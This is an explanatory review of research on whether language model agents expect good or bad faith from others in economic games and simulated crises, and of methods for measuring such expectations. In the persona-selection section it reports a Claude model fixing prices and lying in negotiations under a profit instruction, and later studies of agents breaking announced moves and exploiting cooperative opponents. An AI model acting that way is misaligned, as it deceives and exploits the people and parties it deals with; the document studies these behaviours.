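# Do Language Model Agents Expect Good or Bad Faith from Others? Default Assumptions in Strategic Simulations

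## What does it mean for a model to assume good or bad faith?

Researchers use language models to play the parties in simulated crises, negotiations and economic games. What a model does in such a game depends partly on what it expects from the other side. Suppose a model plays a government whose neighbour has been enriching uranium and now offers to admit inspectors to its three known sites. The model can lift sanctions, stall or strike, and it cannot choose sensibly without some view of whether the offer is sincere. If the prompt does not make this clear, that view has to come from the model's training or from the wording of the task.

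A model set up this way is a language model agent. It receives a situation as text and answers with an action, which the simulation then carries out. The text may contain a persona, which describes the traits, aims or values the model is to adopt ("you are a general who has never trusted the neighbour"). It may instead contain only a role label, which names a position, such as "Government" or "Player A". A default agent has a task and perhaps a role label, but no description of a character or its motives. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used prompts close to this minimum. They gave the rules, the payoffs and the history of play, and described the opponent only as "another player". The options were labelled with neutral letters, such as J and F, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not influence the choice.

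A party acts in good faith if it means what it signals, keeps its commitments and does not try to exploit the other party. Bad faith is signalling or promising something one does not intend to do, or dealing with others in order to exploit them. An agent's good-faith prior is the probability it assigns to another party acting in good faith before it has any evidence about that party.

An agent's prior affects how it interprets later evidence. Suppose sincere governments make an inspection offer in 80 per cent of crises like this one, and insincere governments make it in 40 per cent, to buy time. If an agent's prior probability that its neighbour is sincere is p, Bayes' rule says that the probability after the offer should be 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.4(1 − p)). An agent that started at 0.7 ends at 0.82, and an agent that started at 0.3 ends at 0.46. The offer makes both agents more trusting, but the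 second still thinks the neighbour is probably insincere. The lower prior isn't necessarily a mistake, because 0.3 is the right starting point if only three neighbours in ten deal honestly.

### What bad faith leaves out

Unwelcome conduct can come from bad faith, open self-interest or incompetence. Suppose a government wants to inspect three of its neighbour's sites as part of a deal. If the neighbour opens two and says it is refusing the third because it keeps missile designs there, it is openly pursuing its own interest. If it opens all three after trucking the centrifuges away by night, it is acting in bad faith. If the inspectors find a locked gate because the ministry forgot to tell the guards, the neighbour is merely incompetent. The government fails to learn what it wanted to know in all three cases, but the sensible response is to bargain over the third site in the first, call off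 the deal in the second, and telephone the ministry in the third. To choose among these responses, the government has to make a motive attribution, which is a judgement about why someone acted as they did.

Research on trust does not always distinguish incompetence from bad faith. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, observe that trust between people involves beliefs about benevolence, integrity and intentions, whereas trust in AI systems mainly concerns ability and reliability. But their list of ways an AI system might "betray" someone who relies on it includes failing, hallucinating (producing falsehoods without intending to deceive) and misleading, of which only misleading would be bad faith. An agent that expects little from a partner because it thinks the partner is unreliable may still have a high good-faith prior.

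### Three sources of a hostile move

Suppose the model's government rejects the inspections and strikes. The model may have expected betrayal, taken the offer for a delaying tactic, and struck before the neighbour could finish a weapon. Or it may have believed the offer but struck anyway, because it gave no weight to the neighbour's losses and a weaker neighbour was convenient. The exercise may also have rewarded the strike, for instance by giving points for territory and none for peace. In that case, even an agent that thought well of the neighbour and would avoid harming it in other settings might strike to collect points.

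Only the expectation of betrayal involves the good-faith prior. Each source of a strike calls for a different remedy. Proof that the neighbour is sincere should restrain an agent that feared a trick. It will not restrain an agent that is indifferent to the neighbour, and may even encourage it to strike, because a sincere neighbour is an easier target. If the agent strikes to collect points, the designer of the exercise has to change the scoring. The sources can also combine, and an observer can't tell from the strike alone which of them produced it.

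### Why a default agent still has a character

Training gives a default agent a manner of its own before anyone writes a prompt, so its moves are doubtful evidence of what the underlying model assumes about others. In pre-training, a base model learns to predict the next words of a vast body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful, accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones.

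*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offers one account of that manner. It proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. It uses "persona" for any character a model can simulate, whether or not the prompt describes one. On this account, a default agent is still playing a character even though its instructions don't include a persona, and deleting a persona from a prompt would lead the model to play the Assistant.

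They illustrate the pre-training half with a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. David acts in bad faith because he hides his candidacy from Linda; if he had told her, this would have been open self-interest. To continue such a text well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what he is hiding. The text a base model is trained on includes many people like David and many who kept their word, and post-training builds on what the model learned from it.

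Marks and colleagues count beliefs among the Assistant's traits, along with its goals and preferences. An expectation about strangers is presumably one of those beliefs, but their account leaves open whether the Assistant expects good or bad faith, and only experiments can settle that. A character refined to be helpful and courteous might read others charitably, but it has also practiced refusing harmful requests and might carry some wariness into a negotiation.

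Marks and colleagues base the account partly on work in which researchers found a direction in models' internal activations that has the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human types. The direction also exists in the base models, before post-training. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the Assistant end, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI systems.

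A behavioural test gives more direct evidence about role labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue, in the user's voice, a message announcing a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, a kind of task the model favours, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. So the Assistant's preference affected text written as the user. It may also affect a government's decisions when the model writes under the label "Government".

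The persona selection model remains a hypothesis, and its proponents are unsure how complete it is. They describe several alternatives. In the "shoggoth" view, the underlying model has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any agency belongs to the character. The "router" view lies between these, with a light mechanism that picks which character to run. In the "actor" view, another human-like character plays the Assistant. These differences affect how to interpret a default agent's answer when asked what it expects of a rival. If the operating-system view is right, the answer describes the Assistant, which also governs the agent's moves, but if the shoggoth view is right, the answer might not reflect what the underlying model expects. Marks and colleagues do not think current observations give much evidence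 either way, though they count the lack of coherent goals outside chat transcripts against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

Instructions and scenarios then add to whatever character the model already has. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profits while running a business. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. An agent can therefore act in bad faith under an instruction that mentions only profit, though it is unclear from this episode alone how much the instruction, the commercial setting and the Assistant each contributed. Even Affonso's sparse prompts mention a game, points and a fixed number of rounds, which are familiar from game theory textbooks, where players usually maximise their own payoff.

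### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the evidence on default agents comes from social dilemmas, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Affonso's version, both earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Economists write the payoffs as T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker's payoff, 0), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many also require that 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation yields the largest total.

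Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). In a single round, a player who cares only about points will therefore defect whatever it expects of the other, so its defection isn't evidence of whether it assumes good faith. Expectations matter for players who want to cooperate provided that the other does too, as many people do. Defection in the basic game also isn't bad faith, because the players have promised each other nothing. An agent that predicts defection there is predicting self-interest.

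In experiments with people, cooperation is linked both to payoffs and to beliefs about what the other player will do. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked participants for both a choice and an estimate of how likely the other person was to cooperate. With payoffs held constant, participants who were certain the other person would cooperate were 43 to 58 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who were certain the other person would defect. This is a correlation, and people who mean to defect may assume that others will too. When each participant played eight games with different payoffs, a larger temptation to defect lowered cooperation even among people with the same belief, but this effect disappeared when each person played only one game. A quarter of the students defected in all eight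 games. We can't tell from their moves whether they expected the other person to defect or did not care, and the same problem arises when we try to infer a model's beliefs from its moves.

People cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso takes this figure from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-study of 96 experiments with more than 3,500 participants. The figure is an average over games with quite different stakes. In the eight games of Gächter and colleagues, cooperation ranged from 28 to 64 per cent depending on the payoffs and the players. Researchers disagree about which payoffs matter. Mengel found that the risk of cooperating alone best explained the differences between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data using only the games that met both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, and found that the effect of risk was no longer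 significant, though in a much smaller sample. In their own experiments, the most reliable influence was how much better mutual cooperation paid than mutual defection.

For a single round of a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, 37 per cent is probably a fair benchmark. The game in Gächter and colleagues' set with the most similar proportions had payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20. Students cooperated in it 38 per cent of the time and online workers 40 per cent, although online workers who played only that one game cooperated 53 per cent of the time. Affonso's models, however, played ten rounds against the same opponent, and repetition gives even a selfish player reasons to cooperate early.

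### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. A player who contributes a token gets only 0.4 back, but the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider among three full contributors ends with 44.

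Many experiments show that people contribute to a public good even though each contribution returns less to them than it costs (Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier, 2012). Affonso, citing Zelmer (2003), puts the average human contribution at 37.7 per cent of endowments. Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies covering 711 groups, found that people gave more when each token returned more to them, when they could communicate and when they stayed in the same group. They gave less when they were first asked what they expected others to do, so it seems that asking about a belief can change the behaviour the belief is meant to explain.

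### The trust game

In the trust game, the players move in turn, and the first mover's expectations matter even if that player cares only about money. In the version Yan and colleagues describe, a sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender can pass any part of this to the receiver, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. The receiver then decides how much to send back. If the sender passes x dollars and the receiver returns y, the return ratio is y / (3x), the share of the tripled money that comes back.

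A sender breaks even at a return ratio of one third. The human mean is 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. Yan and colleagues take this figure from *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), a meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. People typically send about half of what they have. A sender who passes $5 to a receiver at the mean gets back $5.58, a gain of only 58 cents. If the sender expects a slightly lower ratio, below one third, keeping the money is the better choice.

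Because the return ratio can take any value from 0 to 1, Yan and colleagues treat the prior as a distribution over possible ratios. They use a beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean is α / (α + β). When a receiver returns y dollars out of 3x, α grows by y and β grows by the amount the receiver kept. A prior therefore has a strength, α + β, as well as a mean, so two models with the same average expectation of strangers could expect different things after a single interaction. Suppose two agents both expect a ratio of 0.372, but α + β is 10 for one and 100 for the other. If each sees a receiver keep all of a tripled $5, the first agent's expectation drops to 0.15 and the second's only to 0.32.

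The receiver in this game has promised nothing, so keeping the money is selfish but not a breach of faith, unless an earlier message encouraged the sender to expect a return. Johnson and Mislin found that the average amount people send depends on whether they face a real person or a simulated counterpart. A model in one of these games may have been told that it faces either one, or told nothing about its counterpart.

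## How can a model's expectation of others be measured?

A model's move reveals what it expects of others only if a different expectation would have led it to a different move. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is therefore unsuitable for a player who cares only about points, because defection scores higher whatever the other player does. The stag hunt is suitable because the best move depends on what the other player does. Two hunters simultaneously choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who chooses stag alone gets 0.

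Suppose a hunter thinks the other hunter will choose stag with probability p. Stag is then worth 4p on average and hare is worth 3, so a hunter who wants the most points chooses stag only if p is at least 0.75. Each choice bounds the hunter's belief, and varying the payoffs narrows the range. If hare pays 2, the threshold drops to 0.5, so a hunter who picks stag in that game and hare in the first must put p between 0.5 and 0.75. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) attributes the contrast with the prisoner's dilemma to the lack of temptation, because a hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who goes for the stag. The trust game has the same kind of threshold at its break-even point, a return ratio of one third.

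Defection can be even more misleading evidence of a model's expectations when play is repeated. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs. One program always cooperated. By rounds 11 to 20, the model gave an average probability of 0.98 to the correct description of this opponent, and its probability of defecting had risen to 0.92. The model was exploiting a player it confidently expected to cooperate, but an observer who saw only the defections might have concluded that it expected to be cheated.

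### What a stag hunt can miss

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four language model agents play a stag hunt for five rounds. If all four choose stag, each gets 10. An agent that chooses hare gets 3, and an agent that chooses stag gets 0 if any other agent chooses hare. In a single round, a payoff-maximiser would choose stag only if it thought there was at least a 0.3 chance that all three others would too. If it expects them to decide independently, that means a probability of about 0.67 for each.

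Before each choice, the agents also broadcast a non-binding, one-word message. This brings the game closer to a test of good faith because an agent can announce "stag" while intending to hunt hare, which is misleading in a way that silently preferring hare is not. How another agent responds to the announcement depends partly on whether it thinks the speaker is sincere.

The threshold holds only for an agent that maximises its own expected points. If the agent dislikes risk, so that its satisfaction grows with the square root of its points, then in the two-player game it needs a 0.87 probability that the other hunter will choose stag before it does the same. If it values the other hunter's points as much as its own, 0.375 is enough. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) uses stag hunt choices to measure attitude to risk. It takes 15 decisions by a language model, subtracts the number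 of stags from the number of hares, divides by 15, and treats a high score as risk aversion. A high score could also be a sign of low trust. Fitting a model of belief to the choices doesn't establish what an agent expects either. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), another study of stag hunts among language models, uses a belief score to describe its agents' behaviour, but cautions that this does not show they hold such a belief internally.

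### Asking the model

The easiest alternative is to ask the model. A researcher can put a direct question ("How likely is Player B to keep this agreement?") or use a trust scale, on which the model rates its agreement with statements about other people. Questions can separate expectations that are hard to distinguish from moves in a game, such as whether the neighbour means its offer, whether it can carry it out, and whether it would still do so if circumstances changed. But the answer has no consequences for the model, and a model trained to be courteous may describe strangers charitably and then deal with them warily. People's answers have a similar weakness. Yan and colleagues note that questionnaires are still the main way to measure people's trust in AI, although people may report distrust and rely on its outputs anyway.

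A forecast of the other party's next move is easier to check, because it can be compared with what the other party then does. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a hide-and-seek game in which each player picks one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The opponents were programs with known rules, so the researchers could compare a model's forecast with the actual probability of each move.

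One study found that a model can play better without forecasting well. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves. One version of this training raised the model's average score as seeker from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match against a program that models how another player learns. Another version also improved its play, but its forecasts on a small set of recorded games had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have got by answering "50 per cent" every time. GPT-5.4, a larger model, was better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. When told what the opponent actually expected, it chose the best available move in 96.3 per cent of 54 decisions, up from 66.7 per cent. When it had to report that expectation from the history alone, its answers were less accurate than a constant guess.

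Asking players for a forecast can also change how they play, as it did in the public goods games that Zelmer reviewed. When GPT-5.4 had to write down an estimate of the opponent's strategy and a predicted move before choosing, it gained about 9 points a match as hider but showed no clear gain as seeker. Qwen2.5-32B lost 27 to 32 points against a program that repeats winning moves and abandons losing ones, though that comparison also involved other differences in prompts and software.

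One way around this is to ask for the model's belief after the move, in a separate conversation. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) did so in five games of hidden information, including poker variants and Liar's Dice. The request for a belief did not include the move, so the model could not adjust its answer to justify it. The study then checked how often the move was a best response to the stated belief. A random move passes this check half the time in the simplest poker game and 12 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice, so agreement has to be compared with chance. Where the models' moves responded to the state of the game, agreement exceeded chance by 19 percentage points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Mistral model, and fell slightly below chance for OLMo. Some of the mismatch may come from the wording, because the belief prompt assumed an opponent that could not be exploited and the move prompt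 described no opponent.

### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can code that text for signs of suspicion. The text may show whether a model attacked a neighbour because it suspected a trick or because the neighbour looked weak, which researchers can't tell from the attack alone. But the written reasoning may leave out considerations that affected the choice.

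Tirapongprasert and colleagues checked this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking the model what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate. They recorded the probability of each possible answer. The belief about the opponent usually settled before the decision did. Against a program that always defected, the belief settled 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning and the decision at 98 per cent. The model therefore seems to form its view partly through the written reasoning. When it ended up misidentifying a tit-for-tat player (one that copies its opponent's previous move), it had held the correct answer earlier in the same reasoning 94.6 per cent of the time, which a coder who read only the conclusion would miss.

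A coder might also miss words that the model was disposed to produce but didn't write. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that estimates such dispositions from the model's internal activations. In 73.9 per cent of rounds, words such as "exploit" and "exploited" appeared among the top 20 candidates at some point but not in the written reasoning. They were more common against the program that always cooperated (22.7 per cent of the segments of a reasoning trace) than against the one that always defected (13.9 per cent), so they may not reflect a fear of being cheated. The model may have been considering how to exploit its opponent, and a list of words doesn't show who would be exploiting whom. Checking 20 candidates for every word of a long text also makes such words easy to find.

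A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, such as an opponent's hidden card or the motive the model attributes to someone. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes on three open models playing matrix games, a version of poker and a game about finding an impostor. They also asked the models the same questions directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five quantities they tested.

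The models made poor use of this information. In about 95 per cent of the matrix games, the best response to the belief that the probe decoded would have scored higher than the model's own play. Sobotka and colleagues also shifted the activations towards a different belief about the opponent. This moved the model's play in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of matrix-game trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In poker, one of the models hardly responded. So even an accurate reading of a model's belief about its opponent may not predict its next move well.

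Probes are also hard to use for measuring a good-faith prior because training them requires known answers. Sobotka and colleagues knew, for example, which card the opponent held, but a prior about a particular stranger has no right answer. A researcher could train a probe on stories about sincere and insincere people and then apply it to a stranger, but would have to show that it still measured the same thing. Some of what a probe finds may also be available directly from the prompt. When Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history of the game, it estimated how often the opponent chose each action almost as well as the probe did, but it did much worse on quantities that required more inference.

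### Iterated in-context learning

Yan and colleagues try to obtain the whole prior, including its spread, from a long series of forecasts. Their method comes from *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), which tested it on GPT-4. The model sees a few examples and makes an estimate from them. A program uses the estimate to generate new examples, which go to the model in a fresh prompt, and the process repeats. Because each prompt contains only a little evidence, the starting point gradually loses its influence and the estimates come to reflect the model's own tendencies.

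Yan and colleagues apply this to the trust game. Each prompt describes five past exchanges, in which the senders passed $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. These amounts were tripled, giving the receivers $75 in total. The prompt asks the model to imagine that it is a behavioural economist studying the experiment and to predict what fraction of 100 tokens a new receiver would return. The model must reply with a single number between 0 and 1. The program treats that number as the chance that a receiver gives back any particular dollar and draws five new sets of returns from the corresponding binomial distribution, keeping the amounts sent the same.

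The Beta-Binomial model describes how an ideal reasoner would respond. A beta distribution with α = 6.3 and β = 10.7 has a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.114, which matches the human data. If a reasoner with this prior sees receivers return $30 of the $75, it adds 30 to α and 45 to β, and its mean becomes 36.3 / 92, or about 0.39. If they return only $15, the mean becomes 21.3 / 92, or about 0.23. The new evidence has much more influence than the prior because it has a weight of 75, compared with 17 for the prior.

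The chain still converges on the prior, because the prior moves every estimate toward its mean of 0.37 while the randomness of the draws averages out. If the reasoner reports its mean each time, the expected distance from 0.37 shrinks by about 18 per cent a round. A chain that starts at 0.9 would on average be within 0.01 of the prior mean after 20 rounds. The real models behaved much like this. Yan and colleagues ran 30 chains of 30 rounds from each of nine starting values from 0.1 to 0.9, giving 270 chains per model. They tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. A standard comparison of variation within and between chains indicated that most had settled within 20 rounds.

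The models differed considerably. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130 (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, where 0 means they are identical). Several models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast, expected receivers to return less than people do. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had two peaks, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a mixture of strategies, though a preference for certain round numbers might produce the same shape. Resemblance to the human prior did not correlate significantly with general ability or with skill at following instructions.

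Yan and colleagues then gave the sender an identity. GPT-4.1's mean prediction ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 across a set of occupations and public figures. In a separate comparison of invented senders, the predicted return ratio was 0.18 for a cold and incompetent sender, 0.20 for one who was only competent, 0.35 for one who was only warm, and 0.45 for one who was both. A formula based on these four cases accounted for 81 per cent of the variation among the occupations and public figures. Yan and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect whom people trust. But the description applied to the sender, while the model predicted how much the receiver would give back. The figures therefore seem to show how generously the model expects others to treat a warm person, not whether it expects a warm person to keep faith.

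### Does the method recover the prior?

The mathematical case for the method goes back to *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), which studied chains of learners who each learn a language from the previous one. If every learner updates by Bayes' rule and then picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chain eventually visits each hypothesis in proportion to its prior probability.

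In the earlier uranium example, sincere governments offer inspections in 80 per cent of crises and insincere ones in 40 per cent. A learner whose prior for sincerity is 0.7 sees whether a government made an offer, decides whether that government is sincere, and generates a new case of the type it chose for the next learner. If each learner picks at random from its posterior, the chain moves from "insincere" to "sincere" with probability 0.59, and from "sincere" to "insincere" with probability 0.25. In the long run it spends 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.25), or 70 per cent, of its time at "sincere", which equals the prior.

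Now suppose that each learner picks the more probable answer, which is "sincere" after an offer and "insincere" after silence. The two probabilities of switching become 0.4 and 0.2, so the chain spends 67 per cent of its time at "sincere". Learners with a prior of 0.4 would pick the same answers, so their chain would also spend 67 per cent of its time there. Learners with a prior of 0.3 would pick "insincere" every time, and their chain would never leave that answer. Griffiths and Kalish show that when learners choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on the amount and quality of the data passed on as well as on the prior.

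Yan and colleagues ask the model for a prediction and describe its answer as an estimate of the posterior mean, which differs from a random draw from the posterior. The difference matters less in their game than in the example above, because the model can answer with any fraction. An ideal reasoner that held the human prior and always reported its mean would still produce a distribution centred on 0.37. But the standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.114, so the method would make the reasoner look more certain about strangers than it was. They ran the models at a temperature of 1, so the answers vary from run to run, but nobody has shown that this variation matches a posterior. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the spreads, and the divergence scores depend on both.

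The Beta-Binomial model treats every returned dollar as a separate piece of evidence, like a coin toss. Yan and colleagues draw this parallel themselves and cite *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) for the coin-tossing case. But a receiver who holds $27 makes one decision about how much to send back, not 27. If a language model treats the five exchanges as five decisions by five people, its prior will count for more than the formula assumes. The program that generates the data will also be based on a different theory of receivers from the language model's, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

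More basically, the method works only if a model updates on the examples in a prompt in a roughly Bayesian way, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge. *AutoElicit* (2024), which compares ways of obtaining priors from language models for use in statistics, treats it as an open question whether a model uses the same prior when responding to examples as it gives when asked. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' updates were fairly close to Bayesian early in a game but became less so later. Prompts as short as five exchanges may avoid the worst of this drift.

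Yan and colleagues tested whether the prior they elicited predicts behaviour. They had GPT-4.1 play the receiver after seeing one past exchange, and compared its returns with the predictions of three priors. The elicited prior did best, with a typical error of 0.119, narrowly ahead of the human prior at 0.127. A uniform prior, which treats all return ratios as equally likely, had a typical error of 0.161. The test examined only how much GPT-4.1 gives back as a receiver, not how much it would risk as a sender, where an expectation of others should matter most.

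The role in the prompt makes this gap more important. The model answers as an economist who watches from outside and loses nothing if the receiver keeps the money. An economist would probably also know that receivers tend to return a bit more than a third. GPT-4.1 might therefore be close to the human average because of what it has read about trust games. A model could give the textbook figure for student volunteers and still expect something quite different from a rival government in a crisis.

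### Do stated beliefs predict behaviour?

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated views on trust with their behavior as senders. It tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 2 27B. Each model first ranked the possible values of a trait, such as age, education or openness, by how willing to trust a person with each value would be. The model then played 50 personas with various combinations of traits and decided how much of $10 to send as each one. The researchers ranked the values again by the average amount sent and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means that they agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

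When the question didn't mention the trust game, the median correlation across nine traits was 0.80 for Gemma and the smaller Llama and 0.49 for the larger Llama. Adding the rules of the game to the question lowered the median to 0.40 for Gemma and the smaller Llama and left it almost unchanged, at 0.50, for the larger Llama. Some rankings were completely reversed. For example, the larger Llama's ranking of age groups was the exact opposite of the one its personas produced. A few of these figures are weak evidence, because a trait with only two or three values can easily produce a perfect correlation or a perfect reversal by chance.

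Mannekote and colleagues also asked for estimates in dollars. These improved the ranking for Gemma, but the median correlation for the smaller Llama fell to zero. The dollar estimates also exaggerated the effects. For all three models, the share of the variation in sending explained by openness differed by more than 50 percentage points between the estimates and the actual amounts.

Repeating a model's stated beliefs in the prompt before it played raised the correlation between those beliefs and its behaviour from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller, but lowered it from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When the researchers supplied slightly altered beliefs instead, the personas' behaviour matched those beliefs poorly in all three models, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.30.

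In a final experiment, each model forecast how much it would send over six rounds as a given persona, against a receiver that always returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5 if it had enough. The model had a description of the receiver, so it didn't have to guess its behavior. The model's errors still tended to grow the further ahead it forecast, except for the smaller Llama against the receivers that returned $3 and $5.

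These older models answered without the long reasoning that newer ones use, and Mannekote and colleagues think such reasoning might bring beliefs and behaviour closer together. The study also concerns beliefs about kinds of people and about the model's own future moves, so it doesn't directly test whether a default agent that claims to trust its partner acts that way. But the models' answers matched their play only loosely, even when the questions described the game they went on to play. This is good reason to doubt that a trust questionnaire can replace observing behaviour. Before relying on one, researchers should check that a model's answers predict its moves in the kind of exercise where the questionnaire will be used.

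## Do default agents expect strangers to cheat in economic games?

The broadest evidence on default agents in economic games comes from Affonso, who gave sparse prompts to 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. Affonso used no system prompt (the standing instructions that often precede a conversation). Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number.

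The models played similarly in auctions and coordination games, but differently when cooperating could lose them points. Affonso classifies ten games as cooperation games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time in these ten games, while GPT-5 Nano did so 1.5 per cent of the time.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the models faced different opponents. Nine frontier models, including Opus, played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The other sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against each other and against copies of themselves, and a model that often meets defectors has less reason to cooperate. Cooperation rates among those sixteen ran from 1.5 per cent to 56.8 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash), still a 38-fold difference. Among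 the nine, they ran from 23.0 per cent (GPT-5.3) to 71.5 per cent, a threefold difference.

Cooperation fell between generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose for Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8 per cent (Gemini 3). Larger models often cooperated more than small ones from the same developer. GPT-5.4 reached 48.4 per cent, and the four larger Claude models were all around 70 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the two small ones.

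Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variance in cooperation and trust than size, reasoning ability or generation does, but supports this with only a table of averages and ranges for each developer, without a formal test. Going by the published rates for individual models, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in cooperation. That figure is inflated because three of the seven developers have only one model in the study, so their averages match their models' rates exactly. The division between the nine frontier models and the other sixteen alone accounts for about 36 per cent. Those two groups also faced different opponents, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of a developer's training from the effects of a model's size or its opponents.

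### What the trust index measures

Affonso's trust index measures "trusting behaviour" on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores range from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The index is based on three games: the trust game, a ten-round version of it, and a game in which an employer sets a wage before a worker decides how much effort to make. Affonso didn't ask the models what they expected to get back, so the index doesn't measure their expectations.

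The amount a model sends depends on its goals as well as its expectations. A sender that cares only about its own tokens would send everything if it expected a return above the break-even ratio of one third, and nothing if it expected less, so sending about two thirds doesn't reveal a particular belief. A model might send that much to increase the combined total or to benefit its partner. In the ten-round version, later amounts also depend on how the partner has behaved.

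GPT-5 Nano's score of 0.03 fits a model that expects receivers to keep the money. It also fits the textbook solution, in which the sender sends nothing because a selfish receiver would return nothing, and a model that merely dislikes risk.

A general expectation that strangers will behave badly should lower both trust and cooperation. LLaMA 3.3 70B doesn't fit that pattern. Its trust index was 0.59, slightly above the average for the Claude models, but it cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time. The battery also includes two stag hunts, which should reveal more about expectations, but Affonso reports how often the players' choices matched, which doesn't distinguish pairs who both hunted stag from pairs who both hunted hare.

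### Trust scores from agents that can lie

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, did ask models how much they trusted each other. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its move, which could differ from the announcement. Researchers can therefore detect bad faith by comparing the plan with the announcement, which they can't do in Affonso's games.

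After each round, every agent saw what the others had announced and done. It then wrote a short assessment of each other agent and gave a trust score, from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") through 3 ("uncertain") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). These assessments went into its next private plan. The table gives the mean trust score in groups of five identical models, followed by the percentage of announcements that the agents broke.

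| Game | The problem | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish | 1.2 / 97% | 2.6 / 27% | 1.1 / 98% |
| El Farol bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 2.8 / 49% | 3.5 / 37% | 1.1 / 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons | Each catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 2.2 / 74% | 2.3 / 54% | 4.3 / 10% |
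| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone must give up a $1 gain, or all lose $5 | 2.2 / 29% | 1.7 / 62% | 1.7 / 66% |
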